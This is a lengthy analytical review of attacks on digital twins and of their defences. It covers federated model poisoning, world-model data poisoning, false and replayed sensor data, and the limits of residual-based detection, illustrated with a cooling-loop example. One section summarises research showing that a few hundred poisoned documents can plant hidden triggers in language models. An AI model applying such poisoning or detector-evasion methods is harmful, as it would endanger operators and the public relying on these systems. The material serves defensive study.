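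In *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested model poisoning on twins that predict mobile data traffic. They used records from Milan and created a twin for each of 100 randomly chosen base stations. The attacker adds fake twins, equal to 20 percent in the main tests, rather than breaking into a real base station. These fake twins see only the global model and send back updates that pull it towards a useless one.

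With honest participants, the average prediction error was 0.281. When the server averaged all the updates, five of the six attacks drove the error above 100, beyond which the researchers did not record exact values. Using the median of each parameter instead, which ignores extreme values, stopped every attack except the researchers' own.

Their defence, GLID, treats each parameter separately, drops values unusually far from the rest and gives more weight to those near the average. It kept the error at about 0.28 under the five older attacks, but under their new attack the error was 72.453. That is more than 250 times the normal error and too high for a network operator to use the forecast, though Zhang, Fang and colleagues present it as a success because the error exceeded 100 with all the other defences.

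The new attack did more damage as the share of fake twins grew. Against the median rule, it raised the error only to 0.284 when 5 percent of the twins were fake and to 0.313 at 10 percent, but at 20 percent the rule failed completely. Controlling which twins may join the training could therefore help more than a better formula for combining their updates.

A result like 72 helps the defender because nobody would believe it. The attack at 10 percent may be more worrying for a real network, because its error of 0.313 is about a tenth worse than normal and an operator could easily blame a busy month.

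### Corruption through retraining

Bad data can enter a digital twin each time engineers retrain it to match ageing equipment. Spirito and Lamb suggest that an attacker could disguise the whole attack as routine retraining to correct for drift.

Suppose that engineers refit the cooling loop's constant every month and accept the new value if it is within 2 percent of the last one. If deposits build up in the flow meter, or someone edits the readings, the constant could move by the full 2 percent each time. After a year of rises it would be

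$$100 \times 1.02^{12} \approx 126.8$$

which is about 27 percent too high, although every single step passed the check. The twin would then call for a flow of 6.3 to hold the outlet at 40 °C, when 5 is enough, and waste pumping energy. Falls of 2 percent are more dangerous. They would take the constant to 78.5 in a year, slightly lower than the faulty flow meter did, and the twin would show 44.5 °C at a flow of 3.2.

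The check fails because it compares each value with one that is already corrupted. Comparing each value with the original 100 and allowing a 5 percent difference would stop the rise in the third month. But this stricter check would also stop a legitimate update after the engineers installed hotter machinery, so someone has to find out why the value changed each time the check stops an update.

The year of small steps is a calculation that no experiment described here has tested. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested a single round of retraining. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action so that a robot or other agent can plan ahead, and it is closely related to a learned twin. They took models trained on a million clean records, mostly of simulated robots, and retrained each one on 5,000 new records, with the recorded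 outcome altered in up to 500 of them.

Performance fell in all 12 tasks, but by very different amounts. A simulated dog's running score dropped by a quarter, from 637 to 478, while a simulated cheetah's fell by only 4 percent. Random alterations usually did less harm, though in two tasks they did more. For the dog, the new records deviated from the old model's predictions by an average of 0.052, compared with 0.051 for clean data, so the average was almost no help in detecting the corruption.

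A detector that adds up small discrepancies over time did not do much better. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, it caught 40 percent of the poisoned sequences when Hu and colleagues made little effort to hide them. When they hid the sequences more carefully, as they did for their main results, it caught 8 percent and performed close to chance.

The retrained models made somewhat larger errors once they were running, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that a poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. But by then the agent is already acting on the model's predictions. The main tests also gave the attacker full knowledge of the original model, which is more than an outsider would have. A preliminary test with less knowledge was only a first step towards a realistic attack.

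### Would a few hundred bad records be enough?

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The largest model was no more resistant than the smallest, though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data.

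A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a million more clean documents would not train the model to respond to it differently. The same could apply to a large neural network that forecasts sensor readings, if the trigger is a pattern that the plant never produces in normal operation.

It does not apply to the cooling loop's constant, because every correct reading reduces the effect of the false ones. If the loop had as many readings as the Frontier data set, about 47,000, and 250 of them showed flows 20 percent too low, the constant would move from 100 to about 99.8, which is harmless. An attacker could shift it further with more extreme values, but those would be easier to find. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their world models. Adding clean records while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed weakened the attack but did not eliminate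 it.

Access to the training data also differs. Language models learn from the open web, and *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of some very large image collections by buying expired web domains. To corrupt the data in a plant's historian, an attacker has to get into the network or compromise a supplier. But a twin often trains on far less data. In a retraining set of 5,000 records, 250 corrupted records would be 5 percent, and an attacker could probably do damage even if the language-model result does not apply to twins.

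The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to digital twins. The idea behind it may apply to hidden triggers in large forecasting models, and it is a good reason not to assume that more clean data will remove such a trigger.

### Filtering and robust training

Defenders can remove suspicious records before training or use a training method that gives those records less influence. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several approaches from earlier research. Outlier methods remove records that lie far from the others. Reject On Negative Impact removes records that make the model less accurate. Other methods use a small trusted data set to guide the training, and *SAGE* cleans data by comparing it with verified examples.

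A simple filter shows both the benefit and the risk of dropping data that fit poorly. Suppose the cooling loop has ten months of records, each covering the same range of flows, and the meter read 20 percent low in the last three. An ordinary fit gives a constant of about 92. If the program drops the three months that fit worst and refits, it removes the faulty months and gets 100.

If the meter was faulty for seven of the ten months, the ordinary fit gives about 84. The three good months now fit worst, so the same filter deletes them and returns 80, which is worse than using no filter.

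The filter can also delete accurate records. If the meter worked all year but hotter machinery raised the true constant to 120 for the last three months, the filter would delete exactly the records needed to update the twin and leave its constant at 100. The filter removes any records that differ from the majority, so it cannot distinguish a fault from a real change.

Hu and colleagues tried a method called TRIM, which repeatedly drops the records that deviate most from the model's predictions. On a walking task, their poisoning attack did more damage with TRIM than without it. They suspect that the poisoned records led TRIM to drop clean ones.

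Trimming can reduce accuracy even without an attack. In the Milan study, after the twins had been updating for a while with no fakes present, the error was 0.266 under plain averaging and 0.296 under the median rule, about 11 percent higher. Zhang, Fang and colleagues attribute this to differences between sites, since a base station with unusual but genuine traffic looks like an outlier. The mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.101 under both rules, so the loss of accuracy was small.

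GLID avoided that drawback, but its cut-off had to be set carefully. When it removed only the lowest tenth of the values for each parameter, nearly every attack succeeded, presumably because a fifth of the participants were fake. Removing the lowest fifth or more stopped the five older attacks. A defender who does not know how many participants are fake has to guess how much to remove.

Defending against corrupted data can also take a lot of computing time. Reject On Negative Impact compares models trained with and without each suspicious batch. This is almost instant for a formula with one constant, but Spirito and Lamb's automatically tuned forecaster took 20 hours to train. Testing 100 batches would take about 12 weeks on the same processor. Defences also use electricity, which is the subject of *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*.

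Defences against hidden triggers in forecasting are still new. *TimeGuard* uses BackTime as its standard attack. Full testing against attacks like *BadTime*, in which the attacker also controls the training process, is left for later work. A defence that works against one published attack may fail against the next, as GLID did.

Adding physical constraints to the training helps only if they include something the attacker cannot change. The records from the faulty flow meter still satisfy the energy balance, but for a smaller heat load than the true one. A penalty for violating conservation of energy would therefore not reveal the error unless an engineer also supplied the true heat load from a separate measurement.

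Shinohara and colleagues base their defence, Secure DeePC, on the same principle. It assumes that the owner has kept some of the old records in protected storage and knows which ones they are. The controller starts with only those records. As trustworthy live readings come in, it combines them with the protected records to reconstruct what the unprotected sensors should have recorded. It can then use all the sensors again, and under certain conditions it eventually performs as well as a controller with a perfect model.

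The method requires the controller to run on fewer sensors for a period, during which it can't guarantee safe limits on the quantities it is ignoring. If the outlet thermometer's records were the unprotected ones, the controller couldn't guarantee the 50 °C limit. The method also needs live readings that nobody has falsified, and protected sensors that provide enough information about the rest of the system. For the cooling loop, a simpler version would be for an engineer to fit a second, recently calibrated flow meter for a day. A few dozen readings from it would show that the constant is 100, which can't be learned by filtering the old records.

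## False live data in a running simulation

A digital twin with good training data and correct physics can still be wrong if it receives false readings while it runs. Suppose the water in the cooling loop leaves at 40 °C, but the thermometer starts to report 30 °C. *A Digital Twin Threat Survey* (Suárez-Román, Sanz-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) names compromised sensors as the main hardware threat to twins, but a worn thermometer could report the same 30 °C without an attacker. In both cases, the damage depends on how the twin combines each new reading with its prediction.

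### How a reading changes the estimate

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) defines a digital twin as a "synchronised state estimator" rather than a forecaster. A state estimator computes the most likely condition of a system from noisy measurements and a model.

The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses to keep an industrial twin in step with its plant. The filter works in two phases. First the model predicts the next reading, and then the filter corrects the prediction by part of the difference between it and the actual reading:

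$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{prediction})$$

The difference in brackets is the residual, and *K* is the gain. For a single temperature, the twin ignores the thermometer at a gain of 0 and copies its reading at a gain of 1. Engineers use a higher gain when the sensor is precise and the model is rough, and a lower one in the opposite case. The correction stops the twin from drifting away from the plant when the model is slightly wrong, but it also adds the sensor's errors to the twin's estimate.

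Assume that the outlet temperature is constant between updates, so that each prediction is simply the previous estimate. The estimate starts at the true 40 °C, the thermometer is stuck at 30 °C and the gain is 0.3. The first update gives 40 + 0.3 × (30 − 40) = 37 °C. The next four give 34.9, 33.4, 32.4 and 31.7 °C, so after five updates the twin is about 8.3 degrees too low. After *n* updates, the error is

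$$10 \times (1 - 0.7^n)$$

The residual shrinks at the same time, from 10 degrees at the first update to 2.4 at the fifth. An engineer who checked the system an hour later might find that the twin and the thermometer agreed almost exactly, because the twin's estimate had moved to the false reading.

Lowering the gain only delays this. With a gain of 0.1, the error is 4.1 degrees after five updates and passes 9 degrees after 22. The twin would also follow real temperature changes more slowly.

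It helps more if the prediction does not depend entirely on the previous estimate. If the twin calculated each prediction afresh from the flow, using 20 + 100/*m*, the prediction would stay at 40 °C and the estimate at 37 °C, three degrees too low, for as long as the fault lasted. But this works only if the flow reading is correct. An attacker who reported a temperature of 30 °C and a flow of 10 instead of 5 would satisfy the energy balance exactly, and the twin would show 30 °C with no residual. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) cites earlier work on false data that evades residual tests by fitting the measurement model.

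### Bias, ramp, replay and delay

The stuck thermometer is an example of constant bias. The table compares it with four other faults in the same simple twin, with a gain of 0.3 and a constant temperature assumed between updates.

| | What the twin receives | Error in the estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | readings 10 °C too low | 8.3 °C after five updates, approaching 10 °C | 10 °C at first, then shrinking |
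| Slow ramp | readings that fall 1 °C further below the truth at each update | 3.1 °C after five updates, and still growing | levels off at 3.3 °C |
| Replay | old readings from normal operation | none until the plant changes, then the whole change | ordinary noise |
| Delay | true readings, three updates late | none while the plant is steady | normal size, but late |
| Missing data | nothing | none until the plant changes, then the whole change | none to calculate |

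A ramp can do as much damage as a sudden bias while producing a much smaller residual. The residual levels off at the size of each step divided by the gain, however large the total error becomes. With steps of a tenth of a degree, the residual would stay at about a third of a degree, which could be within the thermometer's normal noise. The estimate would be ten degrees wrong after just over 100 updates. A sensor that slowly loses its calibration has the same effect.

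In a replay, an attacker records readings during normal operation and sends them again later. The sensor produced every value, so the noise looks realistic. The twin remains correct as long as the plant doesn't change. Suppose the flow drops from 5 to 3.2 during the replay. The outlet reaches 51.25 °C, which is above the alarm limit, while the replayed readings still show a flow of 5 and a temperature of 40 °C. If the twin predicts temperature from flow, the attacker has to replay both sensors. If only the temperature were replayed, the twin would predict 51.25 °C from the true flow, and the difference from the replayed 40 °C would produce a large residual.

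Late readings introduce errors when conditions are changing. If the water warms by two degrees per update and the readings arrive three updates late, each one is six degrees too low. The simple twin assumes a constant temperature, so it already trails such a rise by 4.7 degrees, and the delay brings its total error to 10.7 degrees. Voas and colleagues list accurate timestamps for both the physical object and the twin among their trust considerations. Software can use a timestamp to apply a late reading to the moment the sensor took it, then simulate forward to the present.

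When readings stop, the twin has only its prediction, so in this example it would show 40 °C whatever happened to the water. Software can easily detect the gap, but some systems fill it with the last value they received, which hides the gap and amounts to replaying a single reading.

Weather forecasters often prefer a gap in the data to a bad reading. In March 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) excluded one channel of a satellite instrument because the channel's quality had degraded, according to the centre's log. Gaps can also come from attacks on another organisation's computers. ECMWF's 2025 log records an outage of surface-station and weather-balloon data from 26 January to 15 February after a cybersecurity incident at a data hub in South Africa.

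### Small changes to a learned model's inputs

If the true temperature is constant and the simple filter's first estimate is correct, its later estimates are never further from the truth than the worst reading. A learned model has no such limit, and a tiny change in its input can sometimes cause a huge change in its output.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested this on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast starts from the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, each a grid of 65,160 points. Forecasting centres produce these states through data assimilation, a much larger version of the update step, which merges satellite, balloon and ground observations with the previous forecast. The researchers searched for small changes to the merged states that would make GenCast forecast extreme weather two days later at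 100 randomly chosen population centres.

The attack limited the added noise to 0.25 percent of the typical error in the short-range forecast used in the merging. For a typical temperature error of 1 °C, the typical change would be 0.0025 °C. At this limit, the attack raised the forecast temperature at the target by 24.6 °C on average, the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. The real atmosphere is also sensitive to small disturbances, but such a large response within two days probably reflects a weakness in the learned model.

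The same method could hide real events. Imgrund and colleagues removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, from the forecast for their target region. They also moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of the model, which they consider realistic because developers usually publish the leading weather models. A bigger difference from a real attack is that they changed the merged grid directly. They argue that someone who controlled a single satellite could add this much noise, but they did not test whether false satellite readings would produce the right pattern after merging. They also describe the attack in their abstract as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, but in their method the percentage limits the size of the noise, which can be spread over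 the whole grid.

*Forecasting Fails* (2025) likewise found AI weather models highly vulnerable to altered starting data. These models are not themselves digital twins, but a twin that used one to plan for floods or wind power would have the same weakness.

An earlier experiment by Patterson, Parmar and colleagues (2022), described in *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin*, did involve a twin. They trained a neural network on sensor data from a vehicle's engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes, then added random noise to three of its 15 inputs: the fuel rate, the accelerator position and the selected gear. They conclude that the altered input made the twin classify a real fault as normal, but their published example shows the reverse. The noise increased the anomaly score of a normal recording from 5.79 to 9.72, and the system raised a false alarm, which is less dangerous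 than missing a real fault. Random noise is also a weak test of what an attacker who knew the model could do, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

### A day on a simulated power grid

*Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a day of false and missing data on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid. Buses are junctions where power lines, generators or customers connect, and five of the 14 have generators. The simulated day has 144 ten-minute steps, and demand rises and falls by 15 percent. The study is useful because it records true and reported voltages separately. It does not involve a digital twin, however, because it uses no AI and has no real grid to synchronize with.

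The researchers ran three attacks, each lasting about five hours. In the first, they froze the demand figures at their last value, as if messages had stopped arriving. In the second, they added 0.1 to every reported voltage, on a scale where 1 is the normal voltage. In the third, they multiplied the demand at certain buses by 1.5.

During the second attack, the gap between true and reported voltage was therefore exactly 0.1, or 10 percent of the normal voltage. Tossa and colleagues chose this number, and the program added it after calculating the true voltages, so it is not a finding about grids. The acceptable range runs from 0.95 to 1.05, so every healthy voltage would appear to an operator to be at or above the upper limit. Voltages between 0.85 and 0.95, which are too low, would appear healthy.

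The other two attacks are harder to interpret because the program calculated the state of the grid from the frozen or false demand figures, as if customers had really used that much electricity. On a real grid, a false report doesn't change what customers use. It changes the power flows only if an operator or controller acts on it, and the simulation contains neither. Average line losses rose from 13.29 to 16.89 megawatts during the false-demand attack because of the extra demand, not because of a false reading. During the voltage attack, when nothing acted on the false readings, losses were almost unchanged at 13.16 megawatts.

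The results also contradict Tossa and colleagues' statement that false demand caused more violations (voltages outside the acceptable range). They list 182 violations for false demand, compared with 248 for frozen data and 224 for false voltages. The figure without an attack is 1,014, presumably because it covers the whole day. Per step, there were about 7.0 violations without an attack, 8.0 with frozen data, 7.2 with false voltages and 5.9 with false demand. Half of the buses were outside the range even without an attack, so the count is a poor measure of harm.

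Tossa and colleagues plan to add state estimation and automatic voltage control, which could change the result of the voltage attack. If a controller tried to keep the reported voltage at 1.00 while the readings were 0.1 too high, it would lower the true voltage to 0.90. The display would still show 1.00, so the false reading would both cause a real fault and hide it.

### How errors spread

A false reading can spread within a single twin. The pedestrian-flow twin in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* estimates flow on streets with and without sensors, using a constraint that links the two. If 100 people a minute entered a junction with two exits and the only exit counter reported 60, the twin would infer that 40 left by the other street. If someone changed the count to 30, the twin would infer that 70 did, and the other street has no sensor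 to reveal the error.

One protection is to calculate the same quantity in several ways. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a controller that can switch off selected sensors and build its measurements from the rest. The system must have enough sensors to work without some of them.

Errors can also pass from one twin to another. *A Survey on Digital Twins* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes large networks in which twins exchange data on behalf of the things they represent. For example, two cars out of radio range of each other could share traffic information through their twins.

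Suppose the cooling loop's twin sends its estimated outlet temperature to a second twin, which runs the fans that cool the water. The second twin uses the flow and the rise in temperature to calculate how much heat the fans must remove. At a flow of 5 and the true temperature of 40 °C, the answer is 420 kilowatts. With the false estimate of 31.7 °C, it is about 245 kilowatts. A 21 percent error in the temperature becomes a 42 percent error in the heat because the second twin subtracts the inlet temperature of 20 °C before it multiplies. If it slows the fans to match, the water will return to the machinery warmer than 20 °C and the real outlet temperature will rise.

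The fault is also harder for the second twin to detect. The thermometer's reading dropped by ten degrees at once, but the first twin's filter smoothed the drop into a gradual decline over several updates, and the second twin receives only the smoothed readings.

Voas and colleagues call the spread of errors and corrupt data one of the greatest trust concerns in any system made of other systems. They tentatively suggest wrapping each twin in pre-conditions and post-conditions, which test whether one twin's output is acceptable as another's input. They do not specify the tests or try them out, and the choice matters. A rule that the outlet temperature must be between 20 and 60 °C would accept the false 31.7 °C, but a rule that the calculated heat must be within 5 percent of the electricity the machinery draws would reject it, because the electricity meter does not depend on the thermometer.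 Someone must also decide what happens after a rejection, since blocking the value leaves the second twin with missing data.

Voas and colleagues mention another route through the twin definitions. One definition may be built on another, so a malicious change to the underlying definition could affect every type of twin based on it, even if the twins never exchange data.

### Documented cases

The best-known case of replaying normal readings is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist who analysed the code, found that it recorded normal sensor values and played them back during the attack. Patterson and colleagues mention Stuxnet as proof that attackers can disrupt physical equipment by digital means. The attack did not involve AI or a digital twin.

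A more recent campaign falsified what operators saw. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with CISA, the NSA and other agencies, describes attacks since at least March 2026 on industrial controllers reachable from the internet. The attackers manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning. Victims included local governments, water systems and energy organizations, and some suffered disruption and financial loss. The advisory covers ordinary controllers, not AI or twins, but it matters to anyone who relies on a separate alarm to catch a twin's mistakes. If the cooling loop's 50 °C alarm ran in a controller that the attackers had reprogrammed, it might never sound.

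In a suspected case of tampering in Paris, the apparent motive was simpler, to win a bet on the weather. On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that anywhere else in the city. An anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket won $21,398 by predicting a high of 22 °C, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station, and the service then filed a complaint for tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* describes two such spikes that month. The reports mention no AI or digital twin.

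Interference with satellite navigation is the clearest example of false or missing data reaching models that depend on live observations. Weather balloons use GPS to measure wind, and forecasting models use the results. *The Impact of GPS interference in the Middle East*, which tracked balloons and aircraft by radio, found that interference severely disrupts the reception of balloon signals and leaves the measurements inaccurate or incomplete. The Barents Observer reports that officials suspect jamming of balloons launched from Sodankylä in northern Finland. GPS World reports that satellites can make dramatically fewer atmospheric measurements from navigation signals over some areas. These reports concern weather observations in general. None involves a digital twin, and the problems they describe don't depend on whether the forecasting model uses AI.

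False positions could also affect automatic controls. IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, warns that they could make a runway-overrun prevention system miscalculate an aircraft's stopping distance and brake too much or too little. The warning concerns a possible failure, not a past accident.

The largest recent case is in the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts follow trade using the positions that ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, after war broke out in the region on 28 February 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait when they were not. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* puts the number of affected ships at about 1,100. Some appeared at airports or on top of a nuclear power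 plant. Software can easily reject a tanker at an airport, but a false track across open water is more plausible.

Missing data may have distorted the trade figures more than false data. The International Energy Agency's *Middle East Maritime Chokepoints Shipping Monitor* warns that its AIS-based figures probably understate traffic. It first cites the large and growing share of tankers that have switched off their transponders, then jamming and false positions. The World Trade Organization (2026) measured the effect in its own tracker. Counting only ships with AIS switched on, the number of shipments unloaded had fallen by 85 percent since April. Including the others, the fall was between 80 and 85 percent. Between 15 and 20 percent of shipments therefore remained, while the AIS figures alone showed 15 percent, so they could have missed up to a quarter of the remaining shipments. Both trackers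 are statistical tools rather than digital twins, and AI had no known part in the error.

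## What consistency checks can and cannot detect

Engineers check a digital twin's live data by comparing the readings with one another and with the laws of physics, and they treat a mismatch as a sign of a fault or an attack. Software can use the same idea to reject data that places a tanker at an airport, where ships cannot be. The standard check on a twin's readings is the residual test, which grid operators use to find bad measurements.

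### The residual test

A program first finds the state of the system that best fits all the measurements together. It then takes the difference between each measurement and the value that this state implies, divides it by the sensor's typical error, squares the result and adds everything up:

$$r = \min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is a sensor's measurement, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what the sensor should show if the state is *x*, and σᵢ is the sensor's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ gives precise sensors more weight. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, *r* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate for uncompromised data, often 5 percent, and the distribution gives the threshold for *r*.

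In the cooling loop, the heat load is known, so the only unknown is the flow. With two measurements, flow and outlet temperature, the threshold at 5 percent is 3.84. Suppose the flow meter is typically accurate to 0.1 kilograms per second and the thermometer to 0.5 °C. The true flow is 3.2 kilograms per second and the outlet is at 51.25 °C, but someone changes the flow reading to 5. A flow of 5 should give an outlet temperature of 40 °C, so the residual is 11.25 degrees. The best-fitting flow is about 3.7, which matches neither reading. The sum *r* is about 240, more than 60 times the threshold, so the alarm sounds.

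If the intruder also changes the outlet reading to 40 °C, a flow of 5 fits both readings exactly, so the sum is zero and there is no alarm. The water is still 11 degrees hotter than the display shows.

The test has other limits even when only one reading is wrong. It does not identify the bad sensor, because a true flow of 5 with a thermometer falsified to 51.25 °C gives the same 240. It also often misses small errors. At a flow of 5, a thermometer error of 1.25 °C would set off the alarm only about half the time. Without a flow meter, the test would be useless, because any plausible temperature would be consistent with some flow.

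### Agreement with physics is not truth

Each flow rate in the cooling loop has a matching outlet temperature, and these pairs form a curve. The residual test measures how far the readings are from this curve, so it cannot detect false readings that lie on it.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, define this limit for electricity grids. Their equivalent of the curve is the *measurement manifold*, the set of all readings that obey the grid's physics. To stay hidden from a test with false alarm rate α and threshold τ, altered readings must satisfy

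$$P(d^2 < \tau) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *d* is their distance from the manifold, scaled for sensor noise. In other words, the altered readings must pass at least as often as honest ones. The condition does not depend on how anyone produced them.

Xiao and Weng measured the effect on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, using demand records from a Pittsburgh utility and adding 2 percent noise to the measurements. They set the false alarm rate at 5 percent and tried physically consistent changes of different sizes. They also tried a learned detector, which flags readings that a neural network reproduces poorly.

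| Size of change, relative to the main test | Passed the residual test | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

The residual test is designed to pass 95 percent of honest readings. In the main test it also passed 95.1 percent of the false ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of whether anyone had altered the data. Tripling the size of the alteration raised the alarm rate only to 7.6 percent.

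These figures assume a capable intruder who has a store of past measurements and can alter many meters. Earlier work had shown that someone with a full model of the grid could evade the test. Xiao and Weng show that past data and general knowledge of the physics can be enough. The changes were easier to detect when the intruder had fewer past records or access to fewer meters. On the 14-bus grid, the pass rate fell sharply once the number of altered meters dropped below a critical level. Xiao and Weng also evaluate each set of readings separately, so their study doesn't show whether a detector could catch unusual changes in the readings over time.

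A neural network used as the detector can itself be fooled. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, attacked a network that classified grid measurements as normal or false, and it caught only 30 to 40 percent of the samples designed to fool it. When they added extra, randomly chosen values to its input, it caught 92 to 96 percent. With zeros as the padding, an older method, it caught 93 to 95 percent, so the randomness seems to have added little. The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

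*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao, Weng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limit more directly. Its detector learns the physical relations between measurements from recent data and looks for slight violations. For example, if three identical power lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 equals the flow from 1 to 3. Common methods that rescale each sensor's data separately distort such relations, so Li and colleagues rescale each complete set of readings instead.

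In simulations, the attack shifted the estimated state of the grid by more than 5 percent and left the residual close to zero. The new detector responded clearly on grids of 14 to 118 buses, while a standard outlier method failed on all of them. The new detector became unreliable when the noise exceeded about 1 percent of the grid's reference value. It also has to relearn the relations after legitimate changes. For example, if an operator opens the line between buses 2 and 3, the triangle rule no longer applies.

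This makes hiding harder, but the detector still can't find false readings that obey every relation exactly. The detector's advantage is that the intruder has to estimate those relations more precisely than the defender does.

### Judging data with a twin made from it

The cooling loop's residual test relied on the twin having the correct constant, 100. The twin trained with the faulty flow meter had learned 80 instead, so its forecasts were wrong after a technician repaired the meter. With that twin, the test would flag correct readings, and an operator who trusted the alarm might send the technician back to fix a working meter.

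*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes fault detection, which looks for problems in the real system, from quality assurance, which checks whether the twin still represents that system. Both use the same residual. In one experiment it describes, a mismatch between the temperature and the model revealed that an incubator's lid had been left open. A model that underestimated the incubator's normal heat loss could produce a similar mismatch with the lid shut.

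The alarm threshold can also depend on the data it is meant to check. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, which studies a twin of pedestrian traffic in Melbourne, sets its initial threshold from half a year of readings presumed free of attacks, so that about 1 percent of normal hours should exceed it. If such a period contained 1,000 hours, and corruption had given 20 of them the highest scores, the threshold would fall in the middle of those 20 scores. The detector would accept many equally bad hours as normal. The study describes the clean period as "not verifiable" and as its weakest link.

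*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this kind of contamination much less than attempts to evade a trained detector. Work in other fields has shown that poisoned data can shift what a detector treats as normal. As with corrupted training data, engineers need a measurement from outside the historian to detect the contamination, such as the machinery's electricity use.

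### When should the twin overrule a sensor?

Some systems raise an alarm and also replace the suspect reading with the twin's estimate. *Distributed Snitch Digital Twin-Based Anomaly Detection* (Sadi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated 39-bus grid with wind generators at four buses. Each generator had a twin of its converter, the electronics that connect it to the grid. The twin simulated how the converter should behave and compared the result with the measured signals.

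Each twin also calculated a trust score from its recent residuals:

$$\text{trust} = \exp\left(-\,\text{average of } \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, *r* is a single residual and σ² is the normal variance of the residuals. The score is not a probability, although Sadi and colleagues say it quantifies the probability of compromise. A healthy converter, whose squared residuals average σ², would score only about 0.37. If the residuals doubled, the score would fall to about 0.02. The twins shared their scores to detect an attack on several generators at once.

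The simulated attacks included sudden and gradual false shifts in a control setting and a 20-millisecond delay in the feedback. The twins responded faster than two machine-learning detectors and kept the converter's output closer to its target, with a typical error of 0.05 compared with 0.15 and 0.25 for the detectors. Sadi and colleagues attribute this to the twins' estimates overriding the false values.

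Their detection rates are harder to accept. They report 95 percent accuracy, with false alarms in 10 percent of normal cases and misses in 8 percent of attacks. With those error rates, accuracy on a single set of cases would have to be between 90 and 92 percent, whatever the mix of normal cases and attacks. They also used only ten scenarios for each type of attack.

Even if the two error rates are right, they are too high for automatic replacement in a plant where attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 cases are attacks, the twins would catch about nine and raise 99 false alarms among the other 990, so more than nine out of ten replacements would overwrite a good reading.

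It was right to trust the twin over conflicting readings in the simulation because it used the same control model as the converter and nobody had tampered with it. Neither condition is guaranteed in a real plant. After engineers installed the hotter machinery described earlier, a twin that still used the old constant would replace a correct reading of 50 °C with 45 °C and hide the overheating.

Replacing a sensor's reading with the twin's estimate is much easier to justify when separate evidence, such as a failed self-test, points to a fault in the sensor, and when engineers have recently checked the twin against an independent instrument under similar conditions. Even then, the replacement should be brief, because the twin can drift from the plant's actual state without the sensor's data to correct it.

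### Extra sensors and protected readings

When a sensor reading differs from the twin's value, another measurement can show which is wrong. With three thermometers at the outlet, the twin can use the middle reading. If one shows 40 °C and the others about 51.25 °C, the middle reading is still about 51.25 °C. But if an intruder changes two of them to 40 °C, the middle reading becomes 40 °C and the twin uses the false value.

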